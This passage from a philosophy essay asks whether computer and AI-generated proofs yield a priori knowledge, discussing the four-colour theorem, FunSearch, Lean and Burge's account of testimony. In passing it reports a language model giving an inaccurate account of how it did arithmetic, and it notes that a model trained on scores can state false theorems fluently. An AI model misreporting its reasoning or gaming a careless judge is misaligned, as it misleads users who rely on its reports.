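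She can tell which graph the network is processing at any moment, but not how the network is evaluating it. Duede and Davey conclude that the network has not done her reasoning for her, and that she has only inductive support for the theorem.

That support could be strong. If the network had classified a million test graphs without error, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 3 in a million. The chance of any error among 1,834 similar graphs would then be below about 0.6%. But this assumes that Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs resemble the test graphs, and they did not pick the 1,834 at random.

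Training might also produce a network that answers "yes" to every graph that can be drawn without crossing lines. The mathematician's examples would not rule this out, because the four-colour theorem is true: all such graphs are four-colourable, and her examples of graphs that are not four-colourable must all need crossings. The graph of a map can always be drawn without crossings, so the network would be right about all 1,834 cases, but only because the theorem is true, which is what she was trying to find out. Her test results could not reveal that the network was following this rule.

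Training does produce odd rules. Creel describes how Google researchers generated pictures from a network that classified photographs, to see what it responded to. The pictures of dumbbells included parts of arms, perhaps because the training photographs had always shown someone lifting the weights.

Suppose instead that the network classified one of the 1,834 graphs as not four-colourable, and the mathematician confirmed this by hand. She would then know from her own check, rather than from the network, that the theorem was false. Mathematicians have used networks in roughly this way. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021) describes how a network helped mathematicians notice a connection between algebraic and geometric properties of knots, about which they then stated and proved a theorem.

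### FunSearch

FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that found the cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, combines an opaque generator with code that people understand. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority, skipping any point that would make three points sum to zero. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch ran each version of that function, scored it by the size of the resulting set, and gave the model two of the better versions to improve on. The search took around a million attempts.

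The program can only produce a cap set, however strange the priority function is, because it skips every point that would break the rule. A bad function makes the set smaller. Duede locates the mathematics in the evaluator, which tests whether a set is a cap set, and not in the language model, which had no special training in mathematics. So nobody has to understand the model to know that the result is correct.

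Duede and Davey's claim that a mathematician can easily check the cap set is optimistic for a check with pencil and paper. For any two points, exactly one third point brings the sum to zero, and the mathematician would have to confirm that it is not in the set. The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, so at ten seconds a pair the check would take about nine working weeks. In practice people would use a short program, and they would need to understand that program.

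People could also learn from FunSearch's output, because it was a program and not just a list of points. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program, they noticed that a point's priority depended on whether certain coordinates matched those in the same positions counted from the other end. This helped them write a simpler description of the set, which consists of 128 points with no zero coordinates, 256 with four zeros and 128 with three.

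A proof that people can read followed in November 2026. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, starts from a well-known cap set of 112 points in six dimensions and replaces two of the coordinates with four new ones. Both replaced coordinates are zero in 16 of the points, and each of these becomes eight points. The other 96 form 48 pairs, and each pair becomes eight points, for a total of 128 + 384 = 512. About a page of reasoning shows that no three distinct points sum to zero. Holden used a computer to confirm that the result is FunSearch's set in different coordinates. No one had yet reported a larger cap set in eight dimensions. He also used an AI coding tool to explore constructions and help with the manuscript, but a reader can check the proof without knowing anything about the tool.

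### SAT solvers and fast kernels

Much of the software that mathematicians rely on falls between the simple toy checker and an opaque neural network. A SAT solver, for example, determines whether the letters in a logical formula can be assigned "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. Many problems can be put in this form, including whether a graph is four-colourable. Modern solvers try out values and, when they reach a contradiction, use it to derive a new condition from the old ones. For instance, a solver can derive *q* from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*, or *q*".

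On a problem with millions of conditions, nobody can follow why the solver tries one letter before another, because the choice depends on scores that change constantly. But the order affects only how long the search takes. If each new condition follows from the earlier ones, an answer of "impossible" is correct whatever the order. The algorithm is therefore transparent in the way that matters for correctness.

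The code of fast solvers contains many shortcuts that few users have studied. If the answer is "possible", users don't have to trust the code, because they can check the assignment that the solver found. If the answer is "impossible", many solvers can write out the conditions they derived, and a simpler program can check those.

Lean's official kernel raises the same issue. Its rules are public, but its code, written largely in C++, includes optimisations such as using a fast arithmetic library to multiply large numbers instead of working through Lean's definition of multiplication. Duede and Davey imagine a checker that works "in exactly the way a human would", which taken literally would exclude Lean's kernel. But people use shortcuts too. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 on paper does not add up 97 copies of 83, and she is still reasoning as long as she understands why the shortcut gives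 the same answer.

A programmer who has studied the kernel can have that kind of understanding. Most mathematicians who use Lean have not studied it, so for them the algorithm may be transparent while the code is not. Being able to learn how the code works is not enough to understand it, just as being able to prove a theorem is not enough to know it. By Duede and Davey's standard, the official kernel is therefore mathematically transparent to few people. The others can trust those people or use a checker small enough to read for themselves.

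Comparing programs can reveal errors in code that few people have read. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation with two standard software packages, one in C and the other in Fortran. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Running several independent checkers on a Lean proof can expose errors in the same way. Although agreement between programs is evidence that they work, it does not show how they work.

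### Could the generator become transparent?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network follows. One of their clearest successes came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a very small network that adds two numbers modulo 113. The network gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles, like positions on a clock face with 113 marks. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their angles, and then scores each possible answer *c* by calculating

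cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for a fixed whole number *k*. The cosine is exactly 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for all the others. The best wrong answer still scores about 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several values of *k*. Different wrong answers do well for different values, and only the correct answer scores 1 every time.

This comes close to giving people both the algorithm and the way the weights carry it out. It helps them understand how the network works, but they could already confirm its answers by trying all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

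In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that several medium-sized language models also use something like a clock to add. The same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximates the sum, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They reported that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explaining how a model finds a proof thousands of lines long would be much harder than explaining a two-digit sum.

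The model's mistaken account of its own method shows that a plausible explanation may not describe what a system does. Creel discusses a similar problem with LIME, a tool that explains a network's decisions. For a medical diagnosis, LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour on similar cases and uses it to give the doctor a short list of important symptoms. The list can be useful, but it comes from a formula that the network didn't use to make the diagnosis.

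Even a complete explanation might not justify trusting the generator. Suppose researchers discovered exactly how a language model chooses the next step in a proof, and found that it copies steps from proofs that look similar. They would understand the algorithm and see that it can produce false results. The model's output would count as reasoning done on a mathematician's behalf only if its algorithm were a sound way of establishing the theorem.

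### What opaque output can support

Duede and Davey's first main claim is that people can gain a priori mathematical knowledge directly from a computer's output only if what the computer is doing is mathematically transparent to them. Otherwise, the output may give them inductive support. They can still gain a priori knowledge by checking a proof or counterexample themselves, as with the cap set, but that knowledge doesn't come directly from the computer.

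The strength of the inductive support depends on the system's record, which can include only problems whose answers people have confirmed in some other way. When a mathematician gives an opaque system a problem that nobody has solved, the problem may be much harder than any in the record. If so, the system's success rate is weaker evidence that the new answer is correct than it would be for a problem like those in the record.

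## The argument that unsurveyable proofs give only empirical knowledge

Duede and Davey's example of a transparent program is the one Appel and Haken ran in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same program. He argued that mathematicians knew the theorem only empirically, because nobody could go through the calculations and they had to trust a machine. Whether he was right depends partly on exactly what the machine did.

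### What Appel and Haken's computer did

The proof repairs one that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Kempe also tried to show that a smallest map needing five colours cannot exist. Every map of the relevant kind has a country with at most five neighbours, so he had only a few cases to rule out, and the case of three neighbours is easy.

Suppose instead that the country has four neighbours. We shrink it away and colour the rest of the map with four colours. The hard case is when the neighbours use all four, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around the gap. We follow the chain of red and blue countries from the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbour, we swap red and blue along it, and red becomes free for the missing country. If it does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on one side of the chain frees a colour. With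 five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps, and the first can stop the second from working. Percy Heawood noticed this in 1890, after mathematicians had accepted the proof for eleven years.

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's strategy but replaced his few cases with larger patches of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if one can prove, by methods developed from Kempe's, that it never occurs in the smallest map that needs five colours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain one of these configurations, but none of them can occur in it.

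Mathematicians show that a set is unavoidable by a method called discharging. They give each country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. They assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner, and they count the surrounding sea as a country. If there are *C* countries, *B* borders and *P* corners, Euler's formula gives *P* − *B* + *C* = 2. Each border has two ends and each corner joins three borders, so 3*P* = 2*B*. The total charge is 6*C* − 2*B*, which by these two equations equals 12 for every map. Moving charge between countries does not change the total, so some country always ends up with a positive charge.

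Appel and Haken illustrate this with a simple rule. No country in the smallest five-colour map has fewer than five neighbours, so only countries with exactly five start with a positive charge, equal to 1. Each of them gives 1/5 to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. A five-neighbour country then stays positive only if it borders a country with five or six neighbours. A seven-neighbour country starts at −1, so it becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, and then two of those six must border each other. Larger countries never receive enough to become positive. Every such map therefore contains a five-neighbour country next to one with five or six neighbours.

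That gives an unavoidable set of two configurations, but it does not prove the theorem, because their rings contain only six and seven countries. E. F. Moore had constructed a map with no reducible configuration inside a ring smaller than 12. Robin Wilson reports in his history of the proof that the final version used 487 discharging rules. Appel and Haken applied them by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods.

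The computer tested reducibility. For each configuration, it went through the essentially different ways to colour the surrounding ring and tested whether each colouring could extend inwards, either directly or after swaps like Kempe's. If some could not, the program tried a modified configuration, which left fewer colourings to consider. A ring of six countries has 31 colourings and a ring of 14 has 199,291. Showing that a colouring of the rest of the map can always be made to fit is much harder than colouring one of these small patches by itself, which is how Duede and Davey more loosely describe the task.

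Accounts also differ on the number of configurations. Duede and Davey give 1,834, while Wilson gives 1,936 for the preprint of July 1976 and 1,482 for the paper published in December 1977. The difference doesn't affect the philosophical argument. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

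### The later proofs

Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) recall in *The Four-Colour Theorem* that in 1993 they tried to read Appel and Haken's proof to convince themselves that the theorem was true, but soon gave up. The computer part bothered them less than the part meant to be checked by hand, which was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They wrote their own proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. A person could check the discharging part in a few months and a computer could check it in a few minutes, but reducibility still required a computer.

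Running such a program again is weak evidence that it works. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that repeated runs on the same input cannot reveal programmer mistakes, the most common kind of "computer" error. He first formally proved that part of Robertson and colleagues' code was correct, but this left open whether he had stated correctness in the right way. He resolved this by formalising the entire proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), finishing in 2005 with about 60,000 lines.

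Gonthier's proof still contains a huge calculation. It includes a program that tests reducibility and a formal proof that if the program returns "true" for a configuration, that configuration is reducible. Coq then runs the program on each configuration. One of these results covers some 20 million cases, but its proof is only two lines of code, because Coq does the calculation while checking the proof and keeps no record of the steps.

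### Tymoczko's argument

Tymoczko wrote when only Appel and Haken's proof existed. Womack (1993) explains in *The Crucial Role of Proof* that Tymoczko took ordinary proofs to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can read it through, understand it and check it within a human lifetime. Appel and Haken's proof convinced people, and most mathematicians thought that a formal version existed, but nobody could survey it.

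The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No mathematician has surveyed the proof that the configurations are reducible.
2. Mathematicians believe that they are reducible because a computer gave that result, and this is a good reason only if the machine and its program are reliable.
3. The claim that they are reliable is empirical. It depends on engineering, physics and experience with programming.
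4. Knowledge that depends on an empirical claim is itself empirical.

So mathematicians know only empirically that the configurations are reducible and that the theorem is true. Tymoczko allowed that they might know a priori that the theorem follows *if* the configurations are reducible. But he also concluded that the theorem was the first to be known empirically, that experiments had entered mathematics, and that the concept of proof had to change.

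To show what relying on a computer is like, Tymoczko described a Martian mathematician named Simon, who is so brilliant that his colleagues accept steps in proofs merely because "Simon says" they are correct. Womack replies that people know how computers work but have no idea how Simon does, which is close to the distinction Duede and Davey later drew between transparent and opaque systems. Tymoczko's answer was that anyone who trusts computers more than Simon must have evidence that computers are reliable, and that this evidence is not a surveyable proof.

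He also imagined a supercomputer reporting a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, with a derivation too long for anyone to understand. Mathematicians would probably suspect the computer before they gave up arithmetic. But they would be just as suspicious if a respected colleague announced the same result in a thousand-page manuscript. People demand more evidence for a shocking conclusion whatever its source, so the example does not reveal anything special about computers.

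### Being a proof and knowing that it is one

Israel Krakowski denied that the proof was unsurveyed, since the computer had gone through every step. Tymoczko replied that admitting computers to the American Mathematical Society would not solve the problem. He had a point, because if a mathematician needs a reason to believe that the computer surveyed the proof correctly, we still have to ask whether that reason is empirical.

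In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) joke that they are not entirely convinced that surveying 1,482 configurations exceeds human patience, since the puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga* has 17,495 levels. The comparison works only if checking a configuration takes about as long as playing a level. At five years each, a few dozen of the harder configurations would take more than a lifetime.

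Paul Teller accepted that nobody had surveyed the calculation, but denied that this required a new concept of proof. If a computer uses ordinary methods and makes no mistakes, the result is a proof in the ordinary sense, just as a good mathematician's proof is still a proof even when Teller cannot follow it. People want proofs to be surveyable so that they can verify them. On this view, computers are a new means of verification, as pencils and tables of logarithms once were.

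Teller seems right about the word "proof", since a correct proof does not stop being correct because it is long. Womack adds that formalising a proof usually makes it much longer, so a more exact proof is usually harder to survey. But Tymoczko's four steps are about what mathematicians know, which depends on how they verified the proof. Someone can agree with Teller that a proof exists and still ask what justifies believing that it does.

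The mathematician Edward Swart's reply has a similar problem. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. That may be right if "a priori" means that someone could in principle know the truth by reasoning, but it does not settle what warrant a particular person has. Burge's obscure genius may well have a proof, while the listeners still have only inductive grounds for the theorem. Swart also proposed a new category between conjectures and theorems, which suggests that he did not think computer-assisted results were quite like other mathematical results.

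His comparison of the proof with other proofs by cases was more convincing. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, recount that Swart divided such proofs into three steps: showing that a certain list of cases is enough, drawing up the list, and checking each case. People can check the cases in their heads for some proofs but need a computer for others, and there is no obvious length at which such a proof becomes an experiment.

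### Trusting machines and trusting people

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the four-colour theorem rests partly on empirical evidence, but thought that this was nothing new. Their example was Gauss's method for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, which Tymoczko had used as a model of a priori proof. Write the numbers in two rows:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 49 | 50 |
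| 100 | 99 | 98 | … | 52 | 51 |

Each of the 50 columns adds up to 101, so the total is 5,050. Detlefsen and Luker argued that to be certain of this answer, a person must be certain that the method is sound, the instructions carry out that method, whoever did the calculation followed the instructions, and the reported result is the one obtained. If the four-colour theorem is empirical because it needs such assurances, so is Gauss's sum.

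Detlefsen and Luker were willing to accept that conclusion. Margarita Levin instead used the comparison against Tymoczko, who wanted the four-colour theorem to be a novelty. It would not be one if every calculation were an experiment. Michael Resnik thought the comparison with experiments was apt, because probably nobody involved knew all the mathematics, electronics, chemistry and physics needed to explain why the computer's output was good evidence. But people who add columns of figures do not know how their brains do it either.

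Only some of the items on Detlefsen and Luker's list are empirical. Whether a method is sound is a mathematical question, and so is whether a program correctly carries out that method, once the meaning of the programming language is fixed. Gonthier answered the second question with a formal proof. Whether a physical machine followed the program is an empirical question. Tanswell and Berg mention the flaw in early Pentium processors that made them divide certain numbers incorrectly. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered it when errors appeared in the output of his program for generating prime numbers. No proof about his program could have ruled out those errors.

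A risk of this kind does not make the calculation itself probabilistic. The Miller–Rabin test is probabilistic because it uses randomly chosen numbers to test whether a large number is prime. A composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 40 independent rounds is less than one in 10²⁴. Mathematicians do not count this as a proof, as Tanswell and Berg note, even though an error in a long conventional proof may be much more likely. A perfect machine running correct code could still get the wrong answer from Miller–Rabin if it happened to pick the wrong numbers, but it could not get the wrong answer from Appel and Haken's program.

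Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, describes a similar exhaustive search. In 1989 a computer found that there is no finite geometry of one particular kind, a projective plane that a 111 × 111 table of zeros and ones could represent. A SAT solver recently confirmed the result. Paulson rejects the comparison between such software and a telescope, because observational error has always been part of empirical science. This describes the difference in method fairly, but we still have to trust the computer, and Paulson thinks people are right to be uneasy about depending wholly on a piece of software.

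### Does a small checker make the difference?

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord replied to Tymoczko in 2007, after Gonthier had finished his proof. They argued that Tymoczko and others had failed to distinguish searching for a proof from checking one, and that people need to trust only the small program that does the checking. They concluded that proofs checked this way provide justification that is not fundamentally different from that of a surveyable proof and can sensibly be called a priori.

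Separating searching from checking greatly reduces what people have to trust. In 1976 they had to trust programs that Appel, Haken and their student John Koch had written for this one problem. With Gonthier's proof they have to trust Coq's kernel, which has also checked many other proofs. But knowledge gained with a simpler instrument can still be empirical, as it is with a thermometer that has no moving parts. Gonthier thinks that people can establish the checker's validity "empirically because it does run on many inputs". If that is their only reason for trusting it, Tymoczko's argument applies to Gonthier's proof as well, and only the premise about reliability has become easier to believe.

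Arkoudas and Bringsjord's argument therefore also depends on the claim that relying on a checker is like relying on one's own ability to follow a proof. Mark McEvoy defended a broader version of that view in 2008 and 2013. He argued that a computer's calculations can be an a priori proof even if there are too many for people to survey, and that neither the possibility of error nor beliefs about the computer's reliability make the proof empirical.

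Mikkel Willum Johansen and Morten Misfeldt replied in 2016 that McEvoy's defence fails, although they agreed that the older literature needed correcting. Part of the problem is that Tymoczko used "a priori" in several senses, applying it in a single sentence to truths that are immediately evident, truths that hold by convention, and truths known by reason alone. Johansen and Misfeldt think the most important sense in his argument concerns the mathematical community rather than the individual. That would explain why he stressed that *no* mathematician had seen the proof, since most mathematicians have not read most of the proofs they rely on, but another mathematician usually has.

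McEvoy's view is plausible for the proof itself, whose steps are all logic or arithmetic. It is harder to defend for a mathematician who has seen only the word "true" on a screen, because she has not followed those steps and her belief may depend entirely on what she has heard about the computer. The proof theorist Dag Prawitz concluded that people who rely on the computer know the theorem only a posteriori. According to Secco and Pereira, he added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. Tymoczko thought that computer-assisted theorems were less certain than traditional ones, but this does not follow from their being empirical, since even a proof short enough for anyone to survey can be wrong, as Kempe's was.

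### Long proofs by people

People can also produce proofs that nobody can survey. One example is the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical structures that describe symmetry. The proof combined results from many sources and ran to thousands of pages, and Tanswell and Berg observe that no individual could survey it and understand it as a whole.

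Tymoczko's argument seems to apply to this proof too. A mathematician who believed the theorem had to assume that other people had done their parts carefully, which is an empirical claim. If so, some traditional mathematics also gives only empirical knowledge, so computers are not what makes such knowledge empirical.

Tymoczko could answer that at least one person had followed each page of the classification, whereas nobody had followed most of the four-colour calculation. This is a real difference if what matters is what the community has surveyed. Levin challenges this reply by imagining that the whole population of China shares out the calculations for a proof, with each person doing a small part. Each step has then been followed by someone, but anyone who wants to know the result still has to rely on a vast number of reports. If they can know it a priori, why would they lose that knowledge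 when a machine replaces the people? If they cannot, then our knowledge of the classification is not a priori either.

In practice the human proof may even need more empirical support. Tanswell and Berg report that mathematicians who worked on the classification believed that it contained many errors but that experts could fix them without substantial new mathematics. Strictly speaking, a proof with an error is not a proof, and confidence that the errors are fixable has to come partly from experience with how earlier errors turned out.

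The hand-checked part of the four-colour proof inspired the same kind of confidence. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days. Haken was impressed by what he called the proof's "incredible stability". Wilson explains that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, Appel and Haken could easily replace it with others. When the engineering student Ulrich Schmidt later found a more serious mistake, Haken needed two weeks to correct it.

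So Tymoczko was wrong to think that the four-colour theorem was unique in this respect or required a new concept of proof. But he was right that a person's warrant for a theorem is empirical if they believe it only because a generally reliable machine has confirmed it. This applies to someone who trusts Lean on its reputation, just as it applied to most people who accepted Appel and Haken's result in 1977.

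Not everyone who relies on a machine is necessarily in that position. Tymoczko assumed that a computer's reliability has to be a premise. Burge answers that people can sometimes rely on a computer as they rely on memory, without that premise.

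## The argument that a machine's reasoning can give a priori warrant

Burge's answer to Tymoczko starts with something much older than computers, the use of memory in a long proof.

### Memory in a long proof

Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) begins with a remark by Descartes about long deductions. When a reasoner reaches the last step, she no longer has the earlier steps in view and only remembers going through them. Descartes still thought she knew the conclusion by deduction. Burge sets aside Descartes's claim that such conclusions are certain, but agrees that she knows them by proof and a priori.

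Suppose a mathematician proves on Monday that some large number *N* is odd, and on Tuesday uses this to show that *N*² is odd. We could describe Tuesday's reasoning in two ways:

- *N* is odd. The square of an odd number is odd. So *N*² is odd.
- She seems to remember proving that *N* is odd. Her memory for such things is usually right. So *N* is probably odd, and *N*² probably is too.

The second version has empirical premises about the mathematician and her memory. Burge holds that she normally reasons as in the first version. His main reason, quoted in Christensen and Kornblith's *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997), is that all reasoning takes time and so uses memory. If using memory meant having premises about memory, all reasoning would have such premises.

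Burge calls memory in this role purely preservative. It keeps the lemma available, with whatever warrant she had for it on Monday, and adds no warrant of its own. Her warrant on Tuesday is a priori if she proved the lemma, but empirical if *N* was a population count she got from the census office. If her memory fails, she loses the warrant, so she needs memory even though it is not among her grounds.

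This difference between what makes a warrant possible and what gives it its force matters throughout Burge's argument. A student may need a drawing to follow a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and glasses to see the drawing, but neither is a reason to believe the theorem. Christensen and Kornblith point out that her proof would be just as good if she later learned she had hallucinated the drawing.

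Burge divides warrant into justification and entitlement. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains, a person has a justification when she can cite good reasons for her belief, but she can have an entitlement without citing any, or even having the concept of a reason. A small child who sees a dog is entitled to believe that a dog is there. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) adds that a person is entitled to a belief only if the ability she relies on is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people developed it.

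A rational resource is something that reasoning relies on in this way, such as memory, or eyesight when someone studies a diagram. Burge also includes other people's words.

### Believing what other people say

Burge's acceptance principle is that a person has a right to believe what she understands someone to be presenting as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She does not first need evidence that the speaker is honest or well informed. Graham reconstructs the argument for it:

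1. An intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, meaning a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons.
2. Rational beings are good at finding the truth, so a rational source is a sign of truth.
3. An intelligible assertion is therefore a sign of truth, and people have a default right to believe it.

Any of these signs can mislead. Burge thinks the connections between them follow from the nature of reason, so nobody has to establish them by counting how often people tell the truth. Lying is an obvious difficulty, since it is sometimes rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so even someone who lies rationally goes against that function.

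Graham accepts the principle but doubts this defence of it. Reason may have the function of giving a person true beliefs to act on without having the function of giving them to anyone else. Asserting something is an action, and people decide how to act for practical reasons. Having a function also doesn't guarantee reliability. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but hardly any do. If Graham is correct, people's right to believe each other depends on facts about human social life, so we can't assume it extends to machines with a different history.

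In 1993 Burge also claimed that some beliefs people form in this way are a priori. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) gives the example of Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. Rick needs only to grasp the concepts in her sentence to understand it, whereas he would have to look around to understand "that one is new". He also has to hear her, but Burge argued that hearing only makes his warrant possible, as the drawing does for the student.

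For Rick to know what Sally tells him, his default right to believe her must combine with her own grounds. Burge calls the combination the extended body of warrant. Here everything in it is a priori, so Rick knows a priori that 65,537 is prime. If Sally had told him that house cats are smaller than koalas, his knowledge would have been empirical, because her knowledge of that is empirical. Burge thought that most people first knew Pythagoras's theorem a priori by being told it, as Rick was told about 65,537, before they had seen a proof.

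### From people to printouts

Burge applied this account to computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). A printout that reports a configuration as reducible is intelligible and presents something as true. According to Burge, as quoted by Duede and Davey, people therefore have a default a priori right to accept it. They do not have to infer it from the premise that computers are reliable. Appel and Haken could not give the details of the calculation as their own reasons, but those details, which are all mathematical, belong to the extended warrant.

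The acceptance principle applies to any intelligible assertion, but Duede and Davey use a narrower version that covers only programs that are mathematically transparent to their users. They admit that the term isn't Burge's but think it is close to what he intended, and they cite his example of the obscure genius. Burge denied that the genius's listeners have the kind of a priori warrant that Appel and Haken had.

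This restriction is harder to derive from Burge's principle than it looks. Rick has no idea how Sally established that 65,537 is prime, and could not say what step she had reached. If he can still know it a priori, then a person can get a priori knowledge from a source whose reasoning is not transparent to her. One could reply that Rick may take it for granted that Sally reasons, whereas a user has to understand a machine's steps before she can regard them as reasoning. But this reply does not cover the genius, who also reasons. Perhaps the genius's obscure explanations give listeners a reason for doubt, which suspends their default right. In that case, a good enough track record might remove the doubt and restore the right. So Duede and Davey need a separate argument for requiring transparency, and the best one available is that transparency shows that the machine is doing mathematics.

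### Thermometers and calculators

Being intelligible can't be enough for a priori warrant. A digital thermometer that shows "21 °C" is as easy to read as any printout, but nobody could work out the temperature of a room by pure reasoning. However well a user understands the thermometer, her knowledge is empirical because the extended warrant includes a measurement.

Christensen and Kornblith use a similar example to argue against Burge's whole account of testimony. Ben can learn that it is three o'clock from Mary or from a clock. Either way, he perceives a conventional sign for the time and forms the belief without conscious inference. They see no difference in perception's role, and conclude that if the clock gives Ben empirical warrant, Mary does too. Burge replied in *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997), in a passage Graham quotes, that the connection between words and truth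 runs through a mind, which can make it more than empirical. A clock has no mind, and neither did Appel and Haken's computer, so for printouts this reply has to refer to the programmers' minds.

People can also answer mathematical questions by measurement. Galileo is said to have weighed pieces of sheet material cut to the shape of a wheel and of the area under an arch of a cycloid, the curve that a point on the wheel's rim traces as the wheel rolls. The cycloid piece weighed about three times as much as the wheel piece, and the exact ratio of the areas is three. His warrant was empirical even though the result is geometrical. A computer is also a physical object, and an engineer could describe its output as a measurement of voltages. But unlike anything that happens in a pair of scales, the computer's successive states correspond to steps in an argument, and a user to whom the program is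 transparent knows what those steps are.

A pocket calculator is a more difficult case. Its designers can explain how it multiplies 83 by 97. Most of its users can't, and even fewer can explain how it finds a square root. By Duede and Davey's standard, these users have only inductive support for the answer. Users can misunderstand what a calculator does, which makes this standard less harsh than it may seem. For example, many cheap eight-digit calculators give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3 because they drop the digits that don't fit, so anyone who thinks they do exact arithmetic is mistaken.

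Burge's original account is less strict. A user might get a priori warrant through the designers, as Rick does through Sally, because they understood the method and built the display to present its results. Duede and Davey allow in their preprint that anyone who agrees with Burge that testimony can pass on a priori warrant can get it for the four-colour theorem by reading Appel and Haken's report. The same would be true of a mathematician who accepts a lemma because a colleague says she has proved it.

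### A language model's bare word

Suppose a language model states without proof that some conjecture is true. The sentence is intelligible and has the form of an assertion. Read literally, the acceptance principle gives the reader a default right to believe it, since the principle doesn't mention transparency.

Whether the principle applies depends on whether the model is a rational source. Graham stresses that for Burge it makes no difference whether the source is a human or a Martian, so being a machine would not disqualify the model. But Burge thinks that meaningful assertions normally come from a being that has beliefs and intentions, perceives the world, and acts in it for reasons. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is disputed, and Burge's theory does not settle the question. A model that solves open problems and responds sensibly to objections does much of what a rational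 source does.

Besides requiring skill, the argument assumes that a rational source will normally present what is true. Burge derives this assumption from the functions of reason. A language model's training, however, rewards outputs that score well, and a false theorem can score well if the judge is careless. The model's fluency is therefore weaker evidence of truth than a mathematician's.

The calculator's rational source is its designers, who knew how to multiply and built that method into it. The people behind a model may not be a rational source in the same way, because its developers need not know any method of settling the conjecture, and the people who wrote its training text may never have claimed that the conjecture was true.

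A reader who mistakes the model's sentence for a mathematician's, by contrast, may have a default right to believe it, because Burge thinks that entitlement survives in abnormal conditions as long as a person has no reason to suspect them. Graham's extreme example is a brain in a vat that seems to hear people talking to it. But the reader doesn't know that the sentence is true unless there are good grounds behind it. Once she finds out that a model wrote it, and that models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, she has a reason for doubt that defeats her entitlement.

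An excellent track record might remove that doubt. She would then have the default right again, but only if the model is a rational source. If it is, and it has in effect worked out a proof that it doesn't show, then on Burge's 1993 view she could know the theorem a priori. Duede and Davey would still deny this, because she can't tell what the model did. If the model isn't a rational source, her only support is its track record, and that support is inductive.

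### Objections

Nobody should trust a new program without testing it, and tests are empirical. This seems to make the warrant for the program's results empirical too, because on Burge's account a warrant is empirical if any part of it is. Duede and Davey reply that tests only establish that the computer can carry out people's reasoning for them, and that once people are confident of this, their ground for believing the theorem is the reasoning itself.

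This reply is plausible for someone who understands the program. Suppose a mathematician who has had a fever finds that her temperature is normal and starts trusting her calculations again. The reading has removed a doubt, but it hasn't become a premise in her proofs. Experience shows that new programs usually contain mistakes, which is a reason to doubt them, and tests can weaken that doubt in the same way. Someone who understands the program then still has a ground for the theorem in the method she knows the program follows, while a user who doesn't know the method has only the tests.

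The comparison with memory is imperfect because people have to rely on memory even to test it, whereas they can and should test a program before relying on it.

Another objection is that Burge grants entitlement too easily. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) argues that his view doesn't adequately distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. Someone who believes a crank has the same default right as someone who believes an expert. Burge can accept this because the default right is weak. It lapses as soon as there is good reason for doubt, and it yields knowledge only if the source has good grounds, which the crank lacks. He even wondered, with some exaggeration, whether it could ever be the last word "for anyone over the age of eleven". This reply answers the objection as far as knowledge is concerned, but it doesn't help someone decide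 whom to believe. Two users may see the same message that a proof contains no errors, one from a sound checker and the other from a checker with an undiscovered bug. Both have the default right, and neither can tell from the message which of them has knowledge.

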